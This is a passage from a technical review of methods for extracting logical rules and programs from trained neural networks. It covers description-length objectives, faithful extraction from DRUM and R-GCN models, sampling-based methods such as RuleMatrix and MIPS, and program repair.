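Some of that reversal was inevitable. Gradient descent does not favour short fractions, so any network it produces will have a long code, whether or not the network has learned to count. The evidence about local minima is also weaker than it appears in the argument, because Lan and colleagues could inspect only two-dimensional slices through the space of weights. On the slice around the golden network, test accuracy at the lowest point varied with the type of regularisation and its strength, λ. Under L2, the lowest point was a different network with an accuracy of 99.87 per cent. Under L1, accuracy at the lowest point was 100 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 0 at λ = 1.

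### Starting from the right answer

Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six formal languages, from simple counting languages to Toy-English, a small artificial version of English. For each language, they started training from a golden network. If training moves the network away from this perfect starting point, the cause must be the objective rather than bad luck in the search.

They ran three experiments. In the first, a search procedure could change both the network's architecture and its weights. In the second, it could change only the weights. The third used gradient descent. Training with L1, L2 or no penalty pushed networks away from the perfect solution they had started with.

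On Toy-English, the choice of penalty made a large difference to the test gap, which is how far a network's loss on unseen strings is above the best possible loss. The gap was 2.0 per cent with description length, 12.6 per cent with L1, 21.0 per cent with L2 and 39.4 per cent with no penalty.

On the two counting languages, however, L1 came within 0.2 per cent of the best possible loss. Its networks were larger than those chosen by description length, which makes them harder to read but hardly affects their predictions. The network chosen by description length on Toy-English was not an exact solution, since it gave probability zero to a symbol that can occur. In theory such a symbol takes infinitely many bits to encode, so the 2.0 per cent gap understates the mistake. The results also come from a single random seed, and some of the golden networks came from earlier searches that minimised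 description length, so they had an advantage under this objective from the start.

The design also leaves open whether a search that stays at the right answer could find it from another starting point. An earlier paper gives some evidence that such answers can be found. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Lan, Geyer and colleagues used an evolutionary search to minimise the same kind of score. Their networks learned aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and addition, among other tasks, and were small enough for the team to prove that some of them are correct for any input. This is close to what rule extraction aims for, although the problems are small.

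### An objective without a slope

Evolutionary search was necessary because |H| changes in jumps: a weight of 1 takes 7 bits, while a weight of 0.999 takes 43. Gradient descent can't minimise it, so the third experiment had no description-length condition. Soft models depend on gradient descent, so they also can't use this objective directly.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw and colleagues, 2026) presents a differentiable description-length objective for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It measures the description length of the weights using a mixture of bell curves that adapts during training. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

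None of these experiments involved clauses, and the case against L1 is weaker for clauses than for counting networks. In the product formula for rule bodies, suppose that a condition with weight a fails and the correct answer is "false". The body then has truth 1 − a, and the cross-entropy loss is −log a. If this happens in a share q of the training cases, training minimises

−q log a + λa

with a no larger than 1. The minimum is at a = q/λ, or at exactly 1 if q is at least λ. At λ = 0.2, a condition that matters in a quarter of the cases therefore keeps its full weight, because the loss is still falling when the weight reaches its upper limit. A condition that matters in 10 per cent of cases gets 0.5. L1 does move the minimum for rare conditions, as it did with squared error, but it leaves common ones alone.

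Errors also build up differently. A counter that loses a little of its count at each step will fail on a long enough string, whereas a clause without recursion applies only once and can still work with a weight of 0.9. Recursive clauses are closer to the counting case. Rounding also could not have turned the trained LSTM into a counter, because its weights, unlike clause weights, have no particular values to round to.

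### Counting literals and mistakes

Description length can also apply to clauses directly, without a soft model. The motive is noise. Wahlig, in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022), observes that overfitted logic programs tend to contain extra clauses whose only purpose is to cover mislabelled examples. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, introduce a system called MaxSynth that makes such clauses too expensive. The cost of a program is

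number of literals + false positives + false negatives

where a literal is the head of a clause or one condition in its body. A clause with a body has at least two literals, so adding one to cover a single mislabelled pair costs 2 or more and saves 1.

The same arithmetic can count against correct clauses. The grandparent program from the family tree has seven literals, including four that define "parent", and it makes no mistakes on the labelled pairs, so its cost is 7. The empty program has no literals and misses all seven grandparent pairs, so its cost is also 7. One family is too little data to justify the correct program. With a second family of the same shape, the correct program's cost would still be 7, while the empty program's cost would rise to 14.

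MaxSynth generates small programs in order of size and tests each on the examples. It keeps those that cover at least one positive example, even if they also cover some negatives. A solver then looks for the cheapest combination of these small programs. (Programs that are recursive or invent new relations don't enter the combinations, because together they can derive more than they do separately. MaxSynth can still return one as a complete answer.)

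Each test also lets MaxSynth rule out other programs. Adding conditions to a program can't increase the number of positive examples it covers, so MaxSynth can discard any stricter version that has more literals than the number of positive examples the original covers. On one task with 10 per cent noise, such constraints reduced the number of programs tested from 21,025 to 136 and the time from 109 seconds to 2. Hocquette and colleagues prove that the constraints never discard an optimal program, so the system finds one if it has time to finish. None of the gradient methods described so far has this guarantee.

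MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper, an earlier system that accepts no false positives, on 25 of 42 tasks. It was similar on 13 and worse on 4. On a recursive list-processing task with 20 per cent of the training labels randomised, MaxSynth reached 100 per cent accuracy and Popper 54 per cent. MaxSynth's accuracy was between 63 and 76 per cent on four real datasets about drugs for Alzheimer's disease. On one of these, the older system Aleph reached 83 per cent and MaxSynth 74.

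The most instructive failure occurred on data without noise. On a task about learning the rules of a game, MaxSynth, which minimises the number of literals plus the number of training errors, returned a program with five literals and two errors, a total of 7. Popper found a program with 11 literals and no errors, a total of 11. Popper's program was right on all the test cases and MaxSynth's on 75 per cent. MaxSynth would have preferred the longer program only if the six extra literals had removed more than six training errors. As with L1, the objective doesn't distinguish a correct rule that few training examples need from a rule fitted to noise.

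### Pricing the program more exactly

MaxSynth's objective gives one literal the same weight as one mistake, which is convenient but has no deeper justification. *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić et al., 2025) replaces this objective with the length of a message that states the program and then the examples. Naming a relation takes fewer bits if the relation has many known facts, so the score favours general conditions. Each mistake adds the number of bits implied by its probability.

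The message must also specify which examples the learner saw, which fixes a flaw in MaxSynth's simpler cost function. If all the training examples are positive, the rule "everything is true" makes no mistakes and is as short as a rule can be, so it minimises that function. But picking out the examples takes more bits when the rule also covers many other cases. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with three examples drawn from the numbers 0 to 9. Picking them out takes 2 bits with a rule that covers only the four primes, and 6.9 bits with a rule that covers all ten numbers.

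To compare the two scores fairly, they computed both for the same 10,000 random programs on each task. Accuracy did not differ significantly on 30 standard tasks, with or without added noise. The longer calculation helped when data were scarce or one-sided. It improved accuracy by 6.8 percentage points with a single training example, and it was significantly better in 11 of 12 tests that varied the balance of positive and negative examples. A practical search using an approximate version of the score gained 9.2 points on data with only positive examples and 25.9 points on data with only negative ones. Unlike MaxSynth's search, this one isn't guaranteed to return a program with the lowest score.

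## The view that only provable rules should be extracted

Some researchers, many of them at the University of Oxford, accept a rule only with a proof that it holds for the model. Supporters of rounding, who treat leftover weights as noise, and supporters of a new objective, who want to stop those weights from arising, both assume that a short program lies behind the weights. The researchers who require proofs doubt this. Many small weights may together affect the model's predictions, in which case a rule read from the largest weights misdescribes the model.

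Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik examined Neural-LP, an influential differentiable system with its own procedure for extracting rules, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022). They complain that researchers often claimed without justification that such rules "explain" or "approximate" a model, and usually judged the rules only by reading them. They prove that Neural-LP's extracted rules can derive facts the model doesn't predict and can miss facts it does.

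### What a proof must cover

Let M(D) be the facts that the model predicts from a dataset D (any finite set of facts), and let R(D) be the facts that a set of rules derives from D in one round. The rules are sound if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every D, complete if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every D, and faithful if R(D) = M(D) for every D.

Fidelity is a weaker standard because researchers measure it on a sample of inputs. Agreement on a sample can't establish soundness, although a single dataset can refute it. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since an empty program is sound for any model and a program that derives every possible fact is complete.

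In *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) illustrate unsound and incomplete rules with a medical example. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. A model predicts that Alice has flu. The rule "diagnose any disease that a symptom indicates" derives this prediction, but it is unsound because it also derives tuberculosis, which the model doesn't predict. An incomplete set of rules might derive neither disease, leaving the doctor with no explanation for the flu diagnosis.

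### A diagnosis that needs two contacts

Wang and colleagues study DRUM, a 2019 system inspired by Neural-LP. Both systems fill gaps in knowledge graphs, large collections of facts about pairs, such as contact(alice,bob), by following paths from one individual to another. At each step, DRUM can follow any relation forwards or backwards, or stand still, which allows for shorter paths. Each option has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weight of a chain rule is the product of the weights along the matching path. DRUM can also run several sub-models in parallel and add their results.

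Wang and colleagues prove that the score for a pair of individuals is then

score(x,y) = ∑ᵣ w(r) × (number of matches of rule r between x and y)

where w(r) is the rule's weight and a match is one way of filling in the variables between x and y. The model predicts the fact if the score exceeds a threshold β.

Suppose the first step has weight 1 on "contact", the second has weight 1 on "diagnose", and every other weight is 0. Alice's score for flu is then the number of her contacts who have flu. With β = 1.5, she needs at least two infected contacts to be diagnosed.

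DRUM's own extraction procedure scores each rule by its weights and keeps those that score above a second threshold, γ. Only one rule here has a positive score:

```
diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,Z), diagnose(Z,Y)
```

The rule's score is 1, so at γ = 1.5 the procedure drops it and returns an empty program, which misses every diagnosis the model makes. At any γ below 1 the procedure keeps the rule, which is unsound because it diagnoses flu after a single infected contact. No value of γ gives a program that matches the model, and rounding can't help because every weight is already exactly 0 or 1.

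### What the theorems establish

Wang and colleagues prove that DRUM's extracted rules are always sound if γ is at least as high as β. One match of a rule adds at least the rule's score to the total, and no weight is negative, so nothing can lower the total. If a rule scores above β, every fact it derives therefore passes the model's threshold. Wang and colleagues also construct a model for which every γ below β gives an unsound program.

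Completeness cannot be guaranteed in this way. Wang and colleagues prove that for some DRUM models, no Datalog program is faithful. Their proof merges two individuals, and the same argument applies to the flu example. Suppose Alice has two infected contacts, Bob and Carol, so the model diagnoses flu. A faithful program must derive the same diagnosis. We can choose a name for Carol that the program doesn't mention. If we then replace her name with Bob's throughout the data, the two contacts become one, but any Datalog rule that applied before still applies, because Datalog doesn't require two variables to stand for different people. The program therefore still diagnoses flu, while the model, which now counts one contact, does not.

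Tena Cucala and colleagues had already proved the corresponding results for Neural-LP. Johnson and colleagues also name path counting as one reason correct rules are hard to extract from these two systems.

### How much the extracted rules miss

A theorem about some models does not establish whether trained models behave this way. Wang and colleagues therefore trained DRUM on 12 benchmark datasets and set γ equal to β to guarantee soundness. The extracted rules could derive less than 7 per cent of the model's predictions at every threshold tested, and sometimes none.

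The rules from Neural-LP did somewhat better on the benchmarks from WN18RR, a standard knowledge graph, where they typically derived between 5 and 30 per cent of the predictions. On the benchmarks from two other graphs, FB15k-237 and NELL-995, they often derived less than 3 per cent. At a threshold of 0.5, the rules derived nothing on any of the 12 datasets.

Tena Cucala and colleagues explain why so few rules are extracted. In their Neural-LP models, a rule's score is the product of seven weights, most of them below 0.5. A rule with seven weights of 0.5 scores about 0.008, so even a threshold of 0.01 excludes it. But if two such rules match the same pair, their scores add up to 0.016 and the model predicts the fact, although neither rule is in the extracted program.

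This is the best evidence that leftover weights can matter, because the small weights that rounding would remove account for most of what these models predict. A supporter of rounding might answer that many of those predictions are wrong. DRUM's precision, the share of its predictions that are correct, was only 48 per cent on one of the FB15k-237 benchmarks. That may be a good reason to prefer the extracted rules to the model, but not to offer them as an explanation of it, since anyone who uses the model also gets its mistakes.

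### Rules that count

Datalog can describe a DRUM model faithfully if its rules may also state that two individuals are different. For the flu example, the faithful program is

```
diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,Z1), contact(X,Z2), Z1 ≠ Z2,
                diagnose(Z1,Y), diagnose(Z2,Y)
```

Wang and colleagues call this a multipath rule. They give an algorithm that turns any DRUM model into a faithful set of such rules:

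1. It lists every possible chain and calculates its weight w.
2. For each chain of two or more steps with a positive weight, it works out how many matches are enough to pass the threshold without other evidence. This is β/w, rounded down, plus 1. In the flu example it is 2, and any further matches make no difference.
3. It goes through every combination of match counts up to these limits, across all chains, and writes a rule for each combination whose total exceeds β.

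The third step makes the algorithm impractical. With ten relations, as in one of the WN18RR benchmarks, there are 20 one-step chains and 400 two-step chains. Even if each chain could only be present or absent, there would be 2⁴²⁰ combinations for each head relation, a number with 127 digits.

A second algorithm avoids this by considering only one dataset. For each fact the model predicts on that dataset, the algorithm finds the paths that connect the fact's two individuals and writes a rule that requires those paths. The resulting rules are sound on every dataset and derive all the model's predictions on the chosen one. The algorithm finished in under three minutes on every benchmark. But its rules may not cover the model's predictions on a new dataset, so the user has to run it again when the facts change.

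### Models that cannot count

Another solution is to change the model so that ordinary Datalog can describe it. Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced the sums in Neural-LP with maximums, so a second match adds nothing to the first. They prove that the original extraction procedure is faithful for the new model if γ = β. Performance was similar overall, and on one benchmark, NELL-995 V4, the F1 score rose from 12.3 to 60.7. (F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true facts that a model finds.)

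Wang and colleagues made two versions of DRUM along these lines. SMDRUM takes the best match within each sub-model and adds the results, while MMDRUM takes the best match overall. For example, suppose one sub-model gives 0.6 for each symptom that indicates flu, another gives 0.6 for each infected contact, and the threshold is 1.

| Model | When it diagnoses flu |
|---|---|
| DRUM | two or more matches of any kind |
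| SMDRUM | at least one symptom and at least one infected contact |
| MMDRUM | never |

Lowering the MMDRUM threshold to 0.5 doesn't solve the problem, because a symptom alone is then enough for a diagnosis. MMDRUM can't combine two pieces of evidence about the same pair. For example, it can't express the rule that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there.

The restrictions make faithful extraction from MMDRUM easy. It only requires listing the chain rules that score above β, which also took less than three minutes. SMDRUM has a faithful program too, but finding it can take exponential time. The F1 scores below show how much the restrictions reduce performance on five of the 13 benchmarks.

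| Benchmark | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 V4 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| NELL-995 V1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995 V4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| WN18RR V2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

MMDRUM was within two points of DRUM on the seven FB15k-237 and NELL-995 benchmarks other than NELL-995 V1, and lost between 6 and 14 points on the four WN18RR benchmarks. Most of its large loss on NELL-995 V1 came with the final step, which stops the model from adding evidence from different sub-models. Being unable to count explains little of the loss, since SMDRUM can't count either and lost only 4 points. The choice of threshold may also have contributed, because every prediction MMDRUM made on this benchmark was correct but it found only 19 per cent of the true facts. The gap was much smaller on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that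 covers all thresholds. MMDRUM scored 66.9 on it and DRUM scored 84.4.

Faithful rules can be false, and that is part of their value. One of the ten highest-scoring rules from MMDRUM on the family data was

```
uncle(X,Y) ← brother(X,Z), uncle(Z,Y)
```

This rule isn't true in general, because a brother of someone's uncle may be that person's father. Since the extraction is faithful, a reader can be certain that the model will classify some fathers as uncles. If the rule only approximated the model, the mistake might have come from the extraction instead.

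### Networks with no sound rules

The DRUM proofs depend on it having no negative weights. Most neural networks do have them, and they can undermine even soundness. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) studies R-GCNs, a popular type of network for knowledge graphs. An R-GCN keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates them by adding up weighted numbers from the node's neighbours. If a weight is negative, a new fact can lower a score and cancel a prediction. This can't happen in Datalog without "not", because a new fact can't stop a rule from applying.

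A very small negative weight is enough to make a rule unsound. Suppose, in a simplified network, that the score for a fact is 3 when a rule's body holds, minus 0.01 for each neighbour of some irrelevant kind, and the threshold is 1. On ordinary data the rule appears to match the network perfectly. But if someone adds 201 irrelevant neighbours, the score drops below 1 and the network no longer predicts the fact, although the rule still derives it. Every other rule with the same head is also unsound, because adding enough irrelevant neighbours blocks the prediction in the same way.

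Morris and colleagues prove this for networks with several layers. They call an output unbounded if some pattern of extra facts can lower it without limit, and they show that no Datalog rule for an unbounded output is sound. They then trained R-GCNs in the standard way on several kinds of data, some of it generated with rules as simple as S(x,y) ← R(x,y). In every trained network, every output was unbounded. One network had an accuracy of 99.66 per cent but no sound rules.

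How worrying this is depends on what one expects from the rules. The theorem puts no limit on the number of extra facts in a counterexample, so some counterexamples may look nothing like data anyone would use. Requiring a rule to be sound on every dataset may be too strict for a network that will only be used on ordinary graphs, and Morris and colleagues themselves plan to look for relaxed definitions. Still, the result shows that near-perfect test accuracy is not evidence that a rule is sound.

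They fix this by setting negative weights to zero after every training step. Adding facts can then never lower a score, so a rule's soundness is easy to check. One builds the smallest datasets in which the rule's body holds, including those where two variables stand for the same individual, and runs the network on each. If the network predicts the rule's head every time, it will also do so on any larger dataset in which the body holds. Networks trained this way also recover many planted rules.

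But a network without negative weights can't learn rules with exceptions. Morris and colleagues tested this on data generated partly by ordinary rules and partly by rules that contain "not". They also tried a milder treatment, setting the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the outputs could no longer fall when facts were added.

| Treatment of weights | Accuracy (%) | Sound rules with one or two conditions |
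|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 0 |
| Smallest set to zero, share above 0% | 79.5 | 518 |
| Smallest set to zero, share above 25% | 71.1 | 957 |
| Smallest set to zero, share above 50% | 69.6 | 3,625 |
| All negative weights set to zero | 66.9 | 3,073 |

The rules contain less information than their counts suggest, because adding an irrelevant condition to a sound rule gives another sound rule. The loss of accuracy is also specific to data with exceptions. On a WN18RR benchmark without planted rules, the network with no negative weights was slightly more accurate than the standard one (95.2 against 94.0 per cent).

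### Taking a network apart exactly

Negative weights are less of an obstacle when the input has a fixed size. *NN2Rules* describes a method for networks whose inputs are categories, such as colour and size. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged (the unit is "on") and turns a negative one into 0 (the unit is "off"). The method divides the possible inputs into regions within which no unit switches between on and off. Within each region the whole network computes a single weighted sum, so its answer is easy to work out.

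In the paper's example, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Two hidden units compute

n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

and the network answers "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0. For a red, medium tomato, both units give 1 and the total is 1, so it is ripe. A big red tomato gives the same result. For a small red tomato or any yellow one, both units give 0 and the total is −1. The network therefore follows the rule "ripe if red and either medium or big", although none of its weights looks like part of a rule.

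The rules are faithful because they agree with the network on every possible input, but there are too many of them. The table covers four networks, each with two hidden layers of only six and three units. The pruned lists leave out rules that apply to no training case.

| Dataset | Distinct positive training cases | Exact rules | Rules after pruning | Fidelity after pruning | Fidelity on the network's errors |
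|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 344 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 6,663 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 414 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For Adult Income, the exact list is seven times as long as a list of every positive training case. Part of this length is avoidable, because the method always considers the features in the same order to save time. This breaks one broad rule into several narrow ones.

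Pruning does not fully solve the problem, because the remaining rules can fail to reproduce the network's errors. On the Nursery data, removing 38 of the 280 rules barely changes overall fidelity, but the remaining rules agree with the network on only about half of the test cases it gets wrong, which are the cases someone debugging the network most wants to understand.

### Models built for exact conversion

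Designers can build a network from pieces small enough to convert completely, instead of taking apart a finished one. *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (2023) describes a network made of truth-table blocks. However a block computes its outputs, one can record them for every combination of inputs and write down an exact logical formula. This avoids the problem with rounding weights of 4, 1.5 and 1.5 on conditions A, B and C. The block's table would have eight rows, which directly give the formula "A and at least one of B and C".

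A table doubles in length with each extra input, so a block with 6 inputs has 64 rows and one with 20 has over a million. *TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) therefore limits the number of inputs to each block and learns which ones to use during training. Quine–McCluskey minimisation, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas, then shortens the result without changing its meaning. Soegeng and colleagues report better predictions and less complex rules than existing methods across 28 datasets. This kind of model has no discretisation gap, because it already uses the discrete connections to make predictions during training. Any loss from limiting the inputs shows up in the model's own accuracy.

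Another recent model, FLARE, also chooses its conditions discretely during training, but it adds up evidence instead of producing a single logical formula. Each rule adds or subtracts points for an answer, multiplied by how fully the rule holds, and the model picks the answer with the most points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, found that most of the performance of such models comes from the points. Random rules with learned points were more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner they tested.

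FLARE beat the other rule learners by 8 to 12 points of F1 on 42 datasets and came within about one point of the best tree-based methods. This fits the result for MMDRUM, which did worst where it could no longer add up evidence. The drawback is that no single rule explains a decision. In one example of predicting a person's income, FLARE's score includes small contributions from 28 rules that hardly apply, in addition to the main ones. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also average several models to make predictions more stable, which can multiply the number of rules.

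### Exact rules that nobody can read

The obvious objection to faithful extraction is that the extracted program may be unreadable too. Wang and colleagues accept that their rules may be hard to interpret because they contain many conditions. On one FB15k-237 benchmark, Morris and colleagues found 13,640 sound rules with only one condition each.

One reply is that a computer can check a program too long for a person to read, for example to see whether a loan model ever treats two applicants differently because of their nationality. This argument is weak when a network has a small, fixed set of possible inputs. Adult Income has only 108,864, so a computer could run the network on all of them and get the same answer without any rules. The argument is stronger for knowledge graphs, because there are infinitely many possible graphs and only a proof can cover them all.

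A better reply is that soundness is useful without completeness. A reader can learn some things that are certainly true of the model from a short list of sound rules, provided the list also makes clear how much of the model's behaviour it leaves out. For DRUM, it would leave out more than 93 per cent of the predictions. The rules for a fixed dataset cover the remaining predictions one at a time, and each rule gives conditions that guarantee its prediction. But each rule includes every kind of path between the two individuals, even if fewer would be enough. Wang and colleagues plan to look for shorter rules and for ways to rule out most of the candidates early. Johnson and colleagues likewise expect that a search over possible rules would significantly improve extraction from GLIDR.

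## The view that rules should be searched for and repaired after training

Some researchers use the trained model only as evidence and write the program with a symbolic search, which can test every candidate exactly. If the first program makes mistakes, the search looks for a change that removes them. On this view, weights that end training between discrete values are less of a problem, because the final program contains no rounded weights.

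The grandparent model whose weights split 0.51/0.49 between father and mother illustrates the appeal of searching for rules after training. Keeping only the heavier relation gave a father-only rule. We can instead run the model on four tiny families, one for each combination of father and mother. It scores 0.26 for a father's father, 0.25 for each mixed line and 0.24 for a mother's mother. All four scores are above the cut-off of 0.2, so the model accepts every combination, and the shortest rule that fits these results is the correct one, "a parent of a parent".

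### Fitting rules to the model's answers

Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, use a trained classifier as an oracle, meaning that they can obtain its answer for any input they choose. They took the idea of sampling new inputs from TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's method for growing a decision tree from a neural network. Their own method has four steps:

1. It estimates how the training data are distributed. For categories, it counts how often each combination of values occurs. For numerical features, it places a small bell curve around each training value.
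2. It draws artificial cases from this distribution.
3. It runs the model on these cases and records the answers as labels.
4. It trains a rule list on the labelled cases. In a rule list, the order matters, because a rule applies only if no earlier rule does.

The method does not use the model's internal workings, so it can be applied to any type of classifier. Ming and colleagues tested it on seven datasets with support vector machines and with neural networks of one, two and four hidden layers. Average fidelity on test data was between 87 and 98 per cent. On a bank-marketing dataset, fidelity fell from 96 per cent for the network with one hidden layer to 89 per cent for the network with four.

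Drawing more artificial cases generally raised fidelity but also made the lists much longer. Ming and colleagues suggest adding cases until fidelity is good or the list passes an acceptable length, such as 60 rules. They also built a visual display for lists of over 100 rules, which few people would read as text.

These fidelity figures apply only to inputs that resemble the training data. Step 1 assigns zero probability to any combination of categories that never occurs in training, so the method never queries the model about it. The rules may be completely wrong on these combinations without affecting measured fidelity.

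### Turning internal states into code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, take their evidence from inside the network. Their system, MIPS, writes Python code for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers called the hidden state. It works as follows:

1. MIPS trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that gets every test case right.
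2. It simplifies the weights without reducing accuracy. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS converts them to a standard form and then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It records the hidden states and looks for a pattern. Four tight clusters can stand for two bits, and a regular grid can stand for whole numbers. For example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2.
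4. It makes a table of the next state and output for every state and input, searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table, and puts them in a loop.

In the network for binary addition, 10,000 recorded states fell into four clusters. MIPS tries all 24 ways to assign two bits to the four clusters and keeps the one with the shortest program. In the resulting code, one bit is the current digit of the sum and the other is the carry, as in addition on paper. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly.

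MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now long out of date, solved 30 from examples alone. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. It solved binary addition but not addition in bases 3 to 7, and it failed to produce a program that tells even numbers from odd ones.

Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise or non-linearity puts a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fits it exactly. They say a person can still work out the formula from the table, which suggests that a search that tolerates some error might succeed. In other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a list, the hidden state is continuous, so there is no table to extract.

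The success rate of about half comes from unusually favourable models. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task on which no network reached 100 per cent accuracy, so no model in the benchmark has residual error on its task. Small imperfections in the hidden states were still enough to block extraction. A small L1 penalty sometimes helped, because it aligned the grid of states with the axes.

### Programs for attention heads

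A language model can propose the programs when the space of possible code is too large to search systematically. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) applies this to attention heads, components of a transformer that control how information moves between tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token it takes information from, and these weights add up to 1.

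Hayes and colleagues run a language model on simple children's stories and record each attention head's weights. They give a summary of these weights to a second language model, which writes a Python function meant to predict them from the text alone. They score the function, show the second model the function's best and worst cases, and ask for one revision. They keep whichever version scores better on held-out text. Programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

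The score is the overlap between the real weights A and the predicted weights Â:

overlap = ∑ min(A, Â) / ∑ max(A, Â)

Suppose an attention head puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token and 0.3 on the previous one, while a program puts all of its weight on the first. The overlap is the sum of the smaller weights at each token divided by the sum of the larger ones, which is 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54. With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama-3B, though an appendix to the paper gives 61 and 67 per cent for the first two.

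For 96 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best program was one that the second model had written for a different head. A high score therefore means that some program in a large library produces similar weights, which is weaker evidence than if the program written for that head had fitted it.

As a stronger test, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' weights with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average. On six question-answering benchmarks, they could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the heads without a significant loss.

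Much of this behaviour would have survived without the programs, because many heads do little. On the question-answering benchmarks, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama had been removed. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence for the programs, since replacing heads raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. Programs of the wrong kind raised it far more than either, by over 1,000 per cent within the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads replaced.

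Each program also replaces only part of an attention head. It determines where information comes from, but learned weights still determine what information the head passes along, so even a model with every attention pattern written in Python would be far from a readable program.

### Soft weights as a guide to the search

Researchers can also use soft weights to find a program without waiting for the weights to settle. In *Synthesizing Datalog Programs Using Numerical Relaxation*, Si, Raghothaman and colleagues (2019) start with a large set of candidate clauses, up to 1,267 in their tests, and look for a subset that derives all the facts labelled true and none labelled false. They prove this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

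Their system, DIFFLOG, gives each clause a weight between 0 and 1. The value of a derivation is the product of the weights of the clauses it uses, and a fact takes the value of its highest-valued derivation. Training minimises the squared distance of these values from 1 for true facts and from 0 for false ones. It combines gradient-based steps with random jumps that help it escape poor local minima.

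After each step, DIFFLOG lists the clauses in the best derivations of the true facts and those in the best derivations of the false facts. If the two lists don't overlap, it tests the clauses in the first list as an ordinary program. Suppose the parent facts are given, the correct grandparent clause has weight 0.6, and a wrong clause that makes every parent a grandparent has weight 0.3. These weights are far from 1 and 0, but the true facts depend only on the correct clause and the false ones only on the wrong clause, so DIFFLOG can stop and return the correct program.

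Si and colleagues ran DIFFLOG from 32 random starts at once and measured the time to the first solution. DIFFLOG was faster than ALPS, a purely symbolic system, on 19 of the 20 harder benchmarks. On one program-analysis task, it took 1 second, while ALPS took 47 minutes. The exception was a database task, which took DIFFLOG 875 seconds and ALPS 11. That task had many near-solutions that derived every true fact but also a few false ones.

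On ten program-analysis tasks, only 4 of DIFFLOG's 320 runs failed to finish within the time limit, but 125 failed when the random jumps were removed. DIFFLOG's final test requires a perfect fit to the labels, so one wrong label can make it reject the right program.

### Repair as a loop

If a program is nearly right, changing it may be easier than searching for a new one. Suppose extraction gives this program for the even numbers, where succ(Y,X) means that X is one more than Y:

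```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← even(Y), succ(Y,X)
```

The repair has four steps:

1. *Collect the failing cases.* On the numbers 0 to 10, the program accepts all eleven. It is wrong about 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.
2. *Locate the clause at fault.* The first clause derives even(0), which is true. The second clause uses this true fact to derive even(1), which is false. A clause that leads from true facts to a false one must be wrong, so the second clause needs to change.
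3. *Make the smallest change that might work.* Deleting the second clause leaves only 0, so the program loses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Reversing succ has the same effect, since no number comes before 0. Replacing succ with a relation that moves two steps gives the correct program, which is the one ∂ILP learned, with pred renamed step2:

```
even(X)    ← zero(X)
even(X)    ← even(Y), step2(Y,X)
step2(Y,X) ← succ(Y,Z), succ(Z,X)
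```

4. *Retest on every case.* A test on only the five failing numbers would have approved the deletion, which fixes all five but breaks five others.

The table also gives each program's cost under MaxSynth's measure, literals plus mistakes.

| Program | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Literals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Second clause deleted | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
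| succ replaced by step2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both steps written into the second clause | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

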